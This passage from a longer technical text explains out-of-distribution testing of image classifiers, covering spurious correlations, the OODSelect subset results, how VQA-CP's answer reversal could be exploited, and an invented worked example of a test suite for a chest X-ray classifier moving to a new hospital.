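where acc_s is accuracy on the weighted examples. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ controls how strictly it does so. The team used 60 per cent of the models for the search, 20 per cent to choose its settings and 20 per cent for the final measurement.

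| OOD data | Correlation on all examples | Correlation on selected examples | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.89 | −0.77 | 1,000 of 6,122 (16%) |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 0.86 | −0.60 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) |
| Civil Comments (toxic online comments) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) |

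For the X-rays, the detailed results give −0.46 instead of −0.60 at this size, and −0.83 for a subset of 50,000. Either way, the models with better in-distribution scores tended to do worse on a subset that contains a large majority of the X-rays.

In controls run by Salaudeen and colleagues, random subsets usually kept the positive correlation. The examples that most models got wrong mostly gave a correlation near zero, although it reached about −0.5 for one set of tissue slides. Choosing the images least similar to the training data, as measured by another neural network, also didn't produce the strong negative correlations. The effect on the X-rays weakened but persisted when the final measurement used different types of network from the search.

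They also checked whether a few unusual models were responsible by calculating a correlation from only the models' ranks. For the X-rays, the results were similar. But the rank correlation was +0.35 for the 250 PACS sketches, and for 60,000 tissue slides from one hospital it was +0.28, while the ordinary correlation was −0.62. In these two cases, the negative result isn't reliable evidence that better models generally do worse.

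### What a selected subset can prove

A search that can discard examples can reverse almost any comparison between models. Suppose model A gets 600 of 1,000 pictures right and model B gets 700 right, including 200 that A gets wrong. If someone discards 150 of those 200, A is right on 600 of the remaining 850 pictures and B on only 550. B now looks worse than A, even if neither model uses a shortcut.

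On the examples OODSelect chose, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy usually stayed negative even for models that the search had not used. This wouldn't happen if the correlation only reflected random differences between individual networks. The selected examples probably have something in common that causes trouble for models with high in-distribution accuracy.

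However, the team held back models, not examples, for the final measurement, so it is unclear whether the same failures would occur on new pictures. Checking this would require working out what the selected pictures have in common and collecting more like them. Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe the differences and got phrases such as "motion blur" and "extreme weather conditions", but found the descriptions inconsistent.

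The common factor could also be wrong labels rather than a shortcut. If an X-ray is mislabelled, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. The control with the hardest examples doesn't rule out label errors, because it mainly selects examples that nearly all models get wrong. Different labelling rules between hospitals, like those in the pneumonia study, could have a similar effect.

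In the X-ray data, 39 per cent of images in the selected subset were labelled as having no finding, compared with 38 per cent overall, so the search hadn't just favoured one label. Conditions in the category "Pleural Other", which covers the lining of the lungs, were present in 68 per cent of the subset and 61 per cent overall. Salaudeen and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the better models did worse on patients with these conditions. Comparing the models' accuracy on those patients directly would be stronger evidence.

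In the conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples. In another version of the abstract, they write "is often", which is harder to justify from seven test sets that include PACS.

Gender and occupation are correlated in most real data, so a model that uses the link can score well almost everywhere while its errors fall on people who don't fit the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues use this example to answer an objection to the whole approach, which is that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds on average in new data. Many definitions in the field are compatible with that objection. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how researchers often call a correlation spurious only when it fails to generalise. By that standard, if nearly all the cows that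 an app will ever see stand on grass, the app may as well use the grass. Whether relying on such a correlation is acceptable depends on what the model is for, so it can't be judged from an average score alone.

### When the correlation barely changes

In the cow and sheep example, the shortcut still helped on the new test because the background remained a good cue. Once fewer than about 79 per cent of the photographs are aligned, the shape model scores highest, as before, and the model that relies most on the background scores lowest. The line through the same three models can therefore rise on one test and fall on another.

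Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive general conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious cues. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that in the new data, the spurious correlation must either reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise. According to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets the conditions.

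Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that on a misspecified benchmark, models can use every correlation in their training data and still do well. Its main example is a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. It could therefore miss patients who had not yet received treatment. Testing at another hospital would not reveal this if most patients with collapsed lungs there also had tubes.

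Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy. They recommend looking for events that naturally change a correlation, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI reports that they also advise against averaging results across datasets, since the average can hide the result from one informative dataset among several uninformative ones.

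Their argument could explain a well-known result in domain generalisation, which aims to train models that work on data from unfamiliar sources. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a program that compares training methods under the same conditions, with seven datasets, nine methods and three ways of choosing a model's settings. When the team implemented it carefully, plain training, which minimises the average error on the training data, matched the best specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains claimed in earlier papers to inconsistent testing.

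These results could mean that the specialised methods don't work, or that the datasets don't test what the methods are for. Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits turned by different angles, illustrates the second possibility. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports that when upright digits were left out of training, accuracy on them was 95.9 per cent with plain training and 95.3 per cent with a specialised method. When digits turned by 15 degrees were left out, the figures were 98.9 and 98.7 per cent. All ten digits appear at every angle, so the angle gives no clue to the digit, and there is little for a method that avoids shortcuts to correct.

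*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) contrasts the subtle shifts in datasets like those in DomainBed with the strong shifts in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. It also compares OOD accuracy on a version of Colored MNIST.

| Training method | 500 training examples | 2,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 69.0 | 90.0 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 72.0 | 91.0 |
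| Training that penalises use of colour | 74.5 | 91.5 |
| Training on grey digits | 82.0 | 93.0 |

The specialised methods did only slightly better than plain training when the colour cue shifted strongly, and their advantage shrank with more data. Weak tests and weak methods may therefore both have contributed to DomainBed's result.

### What a rising line leaves open

Accuracy on the line describes how models compare with each other, so it can also appear on a test that exposes a shortcut. The model that uses the background most heavily scores 98 per cent on aligned photographs and 60 on conflicting ones, and a generally worse model might score 80 and 40. They would then score 96.1 and 78 per cent on the ordinary test, and 79 and 60 on a test with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting photographs. The model with the higher ordinary score also scores higher on the balanced test, but each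 model loses 17 or 18 points, and the gap between aligned and conflicting photographs shows that both rely on the background. A rising line is therefore a good reason to doubt a ranking of training methods, but someone who has one model and can label the cue can still learn from the test.

The slope of the line also depends on how the models were trained. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks on Colored MNIST with different numbers of wrong labels. In-distribution and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, the networks with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Stopping training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels made the two accuracies rise together again.

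A test that reverses a correlation is hard only for models that haven't seen the reversal in training. When Salaudeen and Koyejo added another part to Colored MNIST in which the link between colour and label was also reversed, the worst accuracy on any part came much closer to the typical accuracy. When they added a part with the link in its usual direction, a large difference remained.

### Tuning a model to the test

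Even a test that shifts the right correlation by a large amount can become uninformative once developers know how it works. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed this for VQA-CP, then the standard OOD benchmark for answering questions about pictures. The benchmark's designers sorted questions into 65 types by their opening words, then divided them so that answers common in training were rare in the test. For example, if most training questions that begin "Is there a" are answered "yes", most such test questions may be answered "no".

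The reversal is regular enough to exploit without looking at the picture. Suppose "yes" is right for 90 per cent of the training questions of one type and 10 per cent of the test questions. A program that guesses "yes" 90 per cent of the time will be right on only 18 per cent of the test questions. If it instead guesses "no" 90 per cent of the time, it will be right on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent.

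Teney and colleagues wrote a program that does this by weighting each answer by the inverse of its frequency in training. They also took an ordinary trained model and blocked its highest-scoring answer. On a yes-or-no question, this usually makes it give the opposite answer. The table compares their accuracy in per cent. The in-distribution figures come from 8,000 questions that the team held out from the training data.

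| Method | Yes-or-no, OOD | Number, OOD | Other, OOD | Yes-or-no, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 79.5 |
| Reversed random guesses | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.02 | 55.4 |
| Trained model without its preferred answer | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 44.1 |

Random guessing beat the best published methods in the comparison on yes-or-no questions, where they scored 72.8 per cent, and on number questions, where they scored 31.1 per cent. Random guessing failed almost completely on the other questions, which have too many possible answers.

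The developers of the published methods may not have meant to exploit the reversal. VQA-CP had no official validation set for choosing a model's settings and deciding when to stop training, so most of the developers used the OOD test set instead. If a setting makes a model avoid answers that were common in training, the model will score well on that test, and the developers will choose that setting without necessarily knowing why it works.

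Another common practice hid the loss of accuracy on familiar data. Developers checked for this loss by retraining the model on VQA v2, the dataset from which VQA-CP was made, and testing the retrained copy. In VQA v2, opposite answers such as "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so a method that avoids common answers has much less effect.

Teney and colleagues measured the difference with a simple training method of their own, which pairs questions with random pictures and penalises the model for giving the right answer, since the picture can't support it. With the penalty at the strength that gave the best overall OOD score, the method reached 55.4 per cent, compared with 52.0 for the best published method, but accuracy on the held-out VQA-CP questions fell from 64.7 to 54.2 per cent. Under the usual check, which retrains the model on VQA v2, accuracy fell only from 59.9 to 57.2 per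 cent, so that check would have missed most of the loss.

A weaker version of the method raised OOD accuracy on the "other" questions from 44.0 to 46.0 per cent. Teney and colleagues think this may be a real improvement, although accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind fell from 55.7 to 53.4 per cent.

Teney et al. still consider VQA-CP useful if developers test the same trained model on both in-distribution and OOD data and focus on questions in the "other" category. They also want future benchmarks to include several types and degrees of shift, so that a single trick is less effective. Choosing a model's settings is still difficult, because in-distribution validation data may favour a shortcut and developers must not use the OOD test data to make the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a domain generalisation method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing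 settings.

### When nobody outside knows the training data

This section has so far assumed that testers know which data are new to the model. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, makes this uncertain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of domain generalisation requires an unseen test domain but doesn't address pretrained weights. A network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs may already have learned to recognise the objects in a supposedly new set of photographs. The paper recommends pretraining without human labels or training from scratch, and using several test domains.

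People who test a finished commercial model can't change its training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2025) explains that older test sets were strictly out-of-distribution in style for models trained on ImageNet. Web-scale datasets cover many more styles and may include the test domains. If the company doesn't publish its training data, nobody outside it can establish that drawings, or even the exact test pictures, are new to the model.

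In the OODSelect experiments, Salaudeen and colleagues ran vision-language models, without further training, on the pictures that had produced negative correlations for other networks. The correlations were strongly positive for these models, at 0.62 for the dataset with the weakest correlation and 0.94 for the X-rays. The team warns against taking this as evidence of robustness. The models may never have trained on either the in-distribution or the OOD pictures, which would make both sets OOD for them, or they may have trained on both, since many of the datasets are public.

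Testers can instead check whether the model's answer follows the cue or the evidence by comparing examples where the two agree with examples where they conflict. They don't need to know how common each kind was in training. They can make new pairs of pictures with and without a suspected cue, as in SpuriVerse, and keep them private so that later models can't learn the answers. If adding an irrelevant umbrella reliably changes a model's answer, the model has a fault whether or not it saw similar pictures in training. If the answer stays the same, the model may have learned to ignore umbrellas in general, or it may have seen many scenes like that one. Varying the scene can make the second explanation less likely, but outsiders can't rule it out.

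## Designing one suite from both kinds of test

Either a broken pipeline or a shortcut can lower a model's score on shifted data, so a test suite needs both sanity tests and out-of-distribution tests, ordered so that each result narrows the possible explanations for the next.

The example in this section is invented. A company has trained a classifier to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from hospitals A and B, and now offers it to hospital C. On held-out X-rays from A and B, the classifier flags 88 per cent of those that show a collapsed lung (its sensitivity) and clears 94 per cent of the rest (its specificity).

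### The task and the suspect cues

The developers start by writing down the intended solution, which is to label an X-ray positive if it shows air between the lung and the chest wall, whether or not the patient has been treated. Treatment is often a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Under this rule, a collapsed lung without a drain is positive, and a lung that has re-expanded with the drain still in place is negative.

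*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) also asks for a statement of the intended impact, which can change which score matters. If hospital C wants to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed yet, the classifier's sensitivity on patients without drains matters far more than its overall sensitivity.

Next, the developers list the cues that must not affect the answer. Radiologists can suggest some, and a model given only the hospital records can reveal others, as in the hip fracture study. Suppose the list contains the hospital, the scanner, the marker for left and right, and the drain. The team can check only the cues that someone has recorded. *Machine Learning for Health* notes that missing metadata, such as the type of device, often prevents testers from finding what lowers a model's performance. The company should therefore ask C at the start for the scanner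 and ward of every X-ray.

*Toward universal representations of the living* suggests freezing the trained network and training a small classifier on its internal features to predict the hospital or device. If the classifier can do this, the cue should stay on the list. However, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* says that a similar test for race and sex is not enough to show what information a model relies on.

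### Gates before scores

The sanity tests come next and act as gates. If one fails, nobody calculates an accuracy until someone has repaired the fault. Otherwise the team might spend weeks looking for a shortcut to explain a score that came from a wrong brightness scale. For hospital C, the gates could require that

- no patient is in both the training data and C's test data (patients move between hospitals, so comparing patient numbers isn't enough);
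- a few reference X-rays reach the network as the same numbers in C's installation as in the training code;
- bone is bright and air is dark in every image, which was not true of the emergency department's stored images at Mount Sinai;
- every X-ray gets a probability between 0 and 1, and gets the same one whatever else is in the batch.

Turning a merely typical value into a gate would be a mistake. An example is requiring C's patients to have heart failure about as often as the national average. *A generative approach for semantic auditing of electronic health records* warns that checks based on the general population can flag valid clinical differences, such as those in intensive care patients.

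### The new hospital, then one cue at a time

The new-source test measures the classifier on a representative sample of C's patients. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* also recommends including especially difficult cases in local tests. The team should score the difficult cases separately, because mixing them into the representative sample would lower the result by an amount that depends on how many they added.

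Suppose the sample from C contains 400 collapsed lungs. Specificity is still 94 per cent, but sensitivity has fallen from 88 to 77 per cent. The team then runs a targeted test for each cue on the list, using whichever of the four constructions fits: splitting existing data, editing images, setting cues against each other, or planting a correlation in training. To test the marker, they can erase it from each X-ray and count how many answers change. To test the drain, they can start by splitting the X-rays they already have.

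| Collapsed lungs | Share at A and B (%) | Share at C (%) | Sensitivity at all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 75 | 40 | 96 |
| Without a drain | 25 | 60 | 64 |

At A and B, overall sensitivity is 0.75 × 96 + 0.25 × 64 = 88 per cent. At C it is 0.40 × 96 + 0.60 × 64, or about 77 per cent. The classifier does no worse at C on either kind of patient, but C has a larger share of patients without drains, on whom it does badly. If C had also drained three quarters of its collapsed lungs, the new-source test would have given 88 per cent and missed the problem. Liu and colleagues reproduce a similar result for a real model, which had an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without.

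Salaudeen's experiments with chest X-rays are another reason to break down the score. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the better models tended to do worse on a subset that differed from the full set in sex, race and the presence of support devices, among other things. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, one of the researchers goes further and says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of the new data. The experiments measured correlations across many models, and a negative correlation doesn't mean that the top model is the worst one. But it does make average scores at A and B a poor way to choose a version for C.

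The last step is to test the classifier on a final set of C's patients, which the developers set aside at the start and never use for tuning. Suppose they instead try 20 versions on the same 400 X-rays and release the best. If every version is really right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 84 per cent on average. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the score is usually inflated by less than this. Once the developers have changed the classifier because of a result on the final set, they need a new set for the next release.

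### Explaining a fall at the third hospital

The fall in sensitivity could have several causes besides a shortcut. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give a small example in which the size of the error can't reveal the cause. A model predicts y as φx. In one version of the example, nature sets y and then produces x by adding noise to it. In the other, nature sets x and then produces y by adding noise. If the mean of the variable that nature sets moves from μ₁ to μ₂, the average squared error changes by

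(1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²)

in both versions. With φ = 0.5 and a mean that moves from 0 to 2, the error rises by 1 whether the outcomes changed or the inputs did. The team therefore needs checks that vary one possible cause and hold the others still.

**Preprocessing.** The team can run A's held-out X-rays through C's installation. The patients, labels and cues are the same, so only the software can change the score. This doesn't test C's scanners, because A's scanners took the X-rays. To compare the scanners, both hospitals can X-ray the same phantom, an object whose structure is known.

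**Labelling.** Hospital C might base its labels on CT scans, which can show small pockets of air that are invisible on an X-ray. To check this, the same radiologists relabel a random sample from A and C under the written rule, without knowing the hospital, the old label or the model's prediction. If sensitivity at C recovers with the new labels, the old labels caused the drop.

**Prevalence.** A change in the number of sick patients doesn't by itself alter sensitivity, which counts only the sick, or specificity, which counts only the rest. It can greatly alter the share of alarms that are right. If one X-ray in ten shows a collapsed lung, that share is

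0.1 × 0.88 / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.06) = 62 per cent.

If only one in fifty does, it is 23 per cent. Staff at C might reasonably complain that the classifier had become much worse, even though it would treat each kind of patient exactly as before.

When C has no labels yet, the team can use the method from *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024). It compares C's X-rays with a reference set, using both the classifier's outputs and features from a second network trained without labels. If either comparison finds a difference, the method estimates the prevalence at C from the outputs and resamples the reference set to match. If the features no longer differ, it attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and checking the outputs again shows whether prevalence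 has changed too.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. It correctly identified changes in prevalence alone 85 per cent of the time with 500 test images and 95 per cent with 1,000. When prevalence and images changed together, it was correct 85 per cent of the time with 1,000 test images. It can't distinguish new scanners from a new kind of patient, and it doesn't measure whether the classifier's answers are right. Comparing features is essential, because comparing outputs alone detected fewer than 5 per cent of the changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients.

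Doctors are more likely to drain large collapses, and small ones are harder to see, so the gap between 96 and 64 per cent might reflect size. To check, radiologists can grade each collapse by size, and the team can compare sensitivity within each grade. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics* made a similar correction by resampling its test sets to account for differences between groups of patients. Previously reported disparities in detecting "no finding" disappeared, but a disparity for Black patients in detecting fluid around the lungs remained.

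People should grade the difficulty, because a score based on a model's confusion partly reflects the shortcut that the team is trying to separate from difficulty. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores difficulty by how much an image confuses a model, and attributes much of the fall in accuracy on OOD datasets to a larger share of confusing images. But an image can confuse a model because its background points to the wrong class.

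To test whether the classifier uses the drain as a shortcut, the team can digitally add a drain to X-rays of healthy lungs, and a heart-monitor wire of similar length to copies of the same X-rays. Suppose the drain raises false alarms from 6 to 30 per cent and the wire leaves them at 6 per cent. This shows that the classifier uses the drain, because nothing else in the pictures has changed, so different labels, sicker patients or smaller collapses can't explain the increase.

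If sensitivity has fallen but the AUC hasn't, the alarm threshold may also need adjusting, as it did for edema on CheXpert.

Several causes can act at once. Zhang and colleagues divide a fall in performance among them with Shapley values, which average each cause's effect over every order in which the changes could happen. Suppose accuracy is 90 per cent under the old conditions, 86 if only the mix of patients changes to C's, 84 if only the scanners change to C's, and 76 if both change. The patients account for 4 points if they change first and 8 if they change second, so their share is 6. The scanners account for 6 points if they change first and 10 if they change second, so their share is 8. The two shares add up to the total fall of 14 points.

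The team will rarely have data with only one of the changes, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the accuracies in between by reweighting the old examples. To use this method, the team must know what causes what and have measured every variable in that causal diagram. The method fails for any kind of case that occurs at C but never did at A or B.

### Which test detects which fault

In the table, "fall only" means that the score is lower than expected but doesn't reveal why.

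| Fault | Sanity gates | Held-out test at A and B | New-source test at C | Targeted drain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's software scales brightness differently | Yes | No | Fall only | Fall only |
| Some of A's patients are in both training and test data | Yes | No | Fall only | No |
| C labels X-rays by a different rule | No | No | Fall only | No |
| The model relies on drains, which are rarer at C | No | No | Fall only | Yes |
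| The model relies on drains, which are equally common at C | No | No | No | Yes |
| The model relies on an unlisted cue that also works at C | No | No | No | No |
| Labels at all three hospitals omit small collapses | No | No | No | No |
| Doctors stop checking X-rays that the classifier clears | No | No | No | No |

Neither kind of test detects the last three faults. A review of individual errors might reveal the unlisted cue, and a comparison with CT scans would reveal the missing labels. The doctors' behaviour isn't a property of the classifier, so the hospital would have to study how they use it.

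The table is also accurate only if the team has built each test well. The brightness gate works only if the reference X-rays pass through the faulty code, and the drain test works only if it contains enough conflicting examples.

### How many X-rays are enough

If the classifier is right on a share p of n X-rays, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose C supplies 1,000 X-rays and 5 per cent of them conflict with the drain cue. That leaves 50, and an accuracy of 60 per cent on them has a margin of about 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. A margin of 5 points requires

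n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 370

conflicting X-rays. A random sample would have to contain about 7,400 X-rays to include that many, so it is much cheaper to search the records for them.

Fifty examples can still be enough to show that something is wrong. If the classifier is right on 90 per cent of the other 950, the gap is 30 points, plus or minus about 14. The team would know there is a gap, but not whether it is closer to 20 points or 40.

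These formulas treat the X-rays as independent. Several X-rays of one patient carry less information than the same number from different patients, so the team should use one per patient or calculate the margin by resampling patients. Roschewitz and colleagues took the same precaution with mammograms by sampling whole exams, each with four images.

When a sanity test produces no failures, the formula gives a margin of zero, so a different calculation is needed. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on r of about 3/n. After 3,000 X-rays without a failure, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 200 failures a year at a hospital that takes 200,000 X-rays. The limit holds only for inputs like those in the sample. If all 3,000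 X-rays came from the outpatient clinic, it does not apply to the portable scanner in intensive care.

### Many groups and a pass mark

Worst-group accuracy depends partly on chance. Suppose the team divides 1,000 X-rays into 20 groups of 50 by age, sex, scanner and drain, and the classifier's true accuracy is 80 per cent in every group. The lowest of the 20 measured accuracies will be about 69 per cent on average. If the team tests each group at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

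The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the test for each group now uses a level of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent, but each group needs about 2.4 times as many X-rays for the same margin. Correcting for 20 groups when only three matter would waste data.

Liu and colleagues use subgroup results to find possible problems, which the auditors should then confirm in a large enough sample. In an audit of a hip fracture detector, for example, the reviewers noticed that many errors involved abnormal bones or joints. They labelled every such case in the data and found an error rate of 50 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent overall. The team at C could name in advance two or three groups on which the model must pass before release, including collapsed lungs without drains, and use results from the other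 groups only to decide what to test next on new patients.

The team should also set the pass marks in advance, because once it has seen a score of 83 per cent, it can easily find reasons why 83 is enough. The marks should reflect the harm each error does. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend ranking test failures by severity, and here a missed collapse could kill a patient, while a false alarm may only take up a minute of a radiologist's time.

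Suppose a classifier passes only if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for its sensitivity in patients without a drain is above 85 per cent. With 138 such patients, an observed sensitivity of 90 per cent has a margin of error of 5 points, which puts the lower end right at the limit. A classifier whose true sensitivity is 90 per cent would therefore fail about half the time by chance. With about 280 patients, it would have an 80 per cent chance of passing. The classifier in the example, with a sensitivity of 64 per cent, would fail with either number of patients.

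Breck and colleagues suggest two kinds of release threshold for each group. An absolute threshold might require an error rate below 5 per cent, and an incremental threshold might require a change of less than 1 percentage point from the previous version. The incremental threshold needs large groups. Suppose both versions have an error rate of 5 per cent, and each is wrong on 2 per cent of the X-rays that the other gets right. Although the new version is no worse, it would fail the incremental threshold about 7 per cent of the time with 1,000 X-rays in the group, and about 30 per cent of the time with 200.

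### Keeping the suite useful

After each change to the code, the developers should rerun the sanity gates, which take minutes. Breck and colleagues recommend adding a test that trains the model for a single step on random data, because this catches many programming mistakes with little computation. They advise against partly training a model and comparing it with a stored result, because training varies from run to run, so such tests fail for harmless reasons and reveal little when they do. Stored results for preprocessing are more reliable, because the same X-ray should always produce the same numbers.

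Each retrained model should go through the held-out test, all the targeted tests and the group thresholds. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. Ten successive losses of 0.9 points would all pass the incremental rule, so there should also be a fixed minimum score. Breck and colleagues then put a new model into service gradually, starting with a small fraction of the traffic, and keep the old version available in case it has to be restored. In a hospital, the new version could first run alongside the old one without its predictions being used in care.

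Testing at a new site requires repeating the whole procedure, including making a new list of cues. Hospital D, for example, might use a different kind of drain or mark urgent X-rays with a sticker.

Performance can also change when nobody has touched the model. *Toward universal representations of the living* cites models for acute kidney injury that continued to rank patients well while their predicted risks became less accurate. It recommends measuring both the ranking and the accuracy of the predicted risks over a moving window of recent patients. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing on a hard stop, a minimum performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the system.

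The team should retire a test when its examples have entered the training data, when developers have used it repeatedly to choose between model versions, or when its labels no longer follow the current labeling rule. A long run of passes isn't enough reason to retire a test, because it may still catch the next mistake. Developers can check whether it still detects faults by running it on a deliberately faulty system, such as one with reversed brightness. They should also keep every version of the test set so they can tell whether a score changed because of the model or the examples.

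Suppose that after release the classifier misses several collapsed lungs in patients who were lying down. A useful response has four steps:

1. Save the original files and reproduce the failure with the same version of the model and software.
2. Decide whether any correctly working system would have to pass. If the software had turned these images on their side, the new test is a sanity gate. If the images were correct, it is a targeted test of the patient's position.
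3. Collect more X-rays of patients lying down, including ones that the classifier got right, to measure how often it fails.
4. Check that the current version fails the new test, then repair it and check that the repaired version passes.

If the repair involves training on some of the new X-rays, the test must use other patients.

### How a published audit differs

Liu and colleagues' audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents and data, testing, and reflection. Like the suite for hospital C, it begins by stating what the system is for, and it defines some groups in advance with help from medical experts. But the audit starts from possible harm, not from the possible faults that the suite is built around. During mapping, the auditors list what could go wrong in the clinic and rank each risk by scores such as severity and likelihood, which both ran from 1 to 4 in the hip fracture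 audit. Liu and colleagues use the ranking only to set priorities, and they warn against treating any particular value as safe.

The audit's three types of test are a review of individual errors, subgroup tests, and adversarial tests that alter the input or seek out the worst cases. None of them is a pass-or-fail check of the pipeline. The auditors collect a diagram of the preprocessing steps, which would show that the software rescales each X-ray but not whether it does so correctly. They give low priority to obtaining the full training data, because errors on that data are a poor guide to errors in use, and rely on a description of it instead. The suite, however, needs the training data, or at least its records, to find cues that predict the label.

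These differences partly reflect who does the work. Hospital staff can carry out much of the audit without seeing the system's code, but the parity tests need the company's cooperation. The audit also covers how to respond to a bad result, such as by adding human checks, excluding some patients or withdrawing the system. Liu and colleagues point out that excluded patients may get worse care and that sudden withdrawal has its own risks. The suite has no such stage, so hospital C would have to add one.

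The company should in turn adopt the audit's review of individual errors. In the hip fracture audit, people noticed the abnormal bones by looking through the mistakes, and the same kind of review could reveal a cue missing from the list for hospital C.
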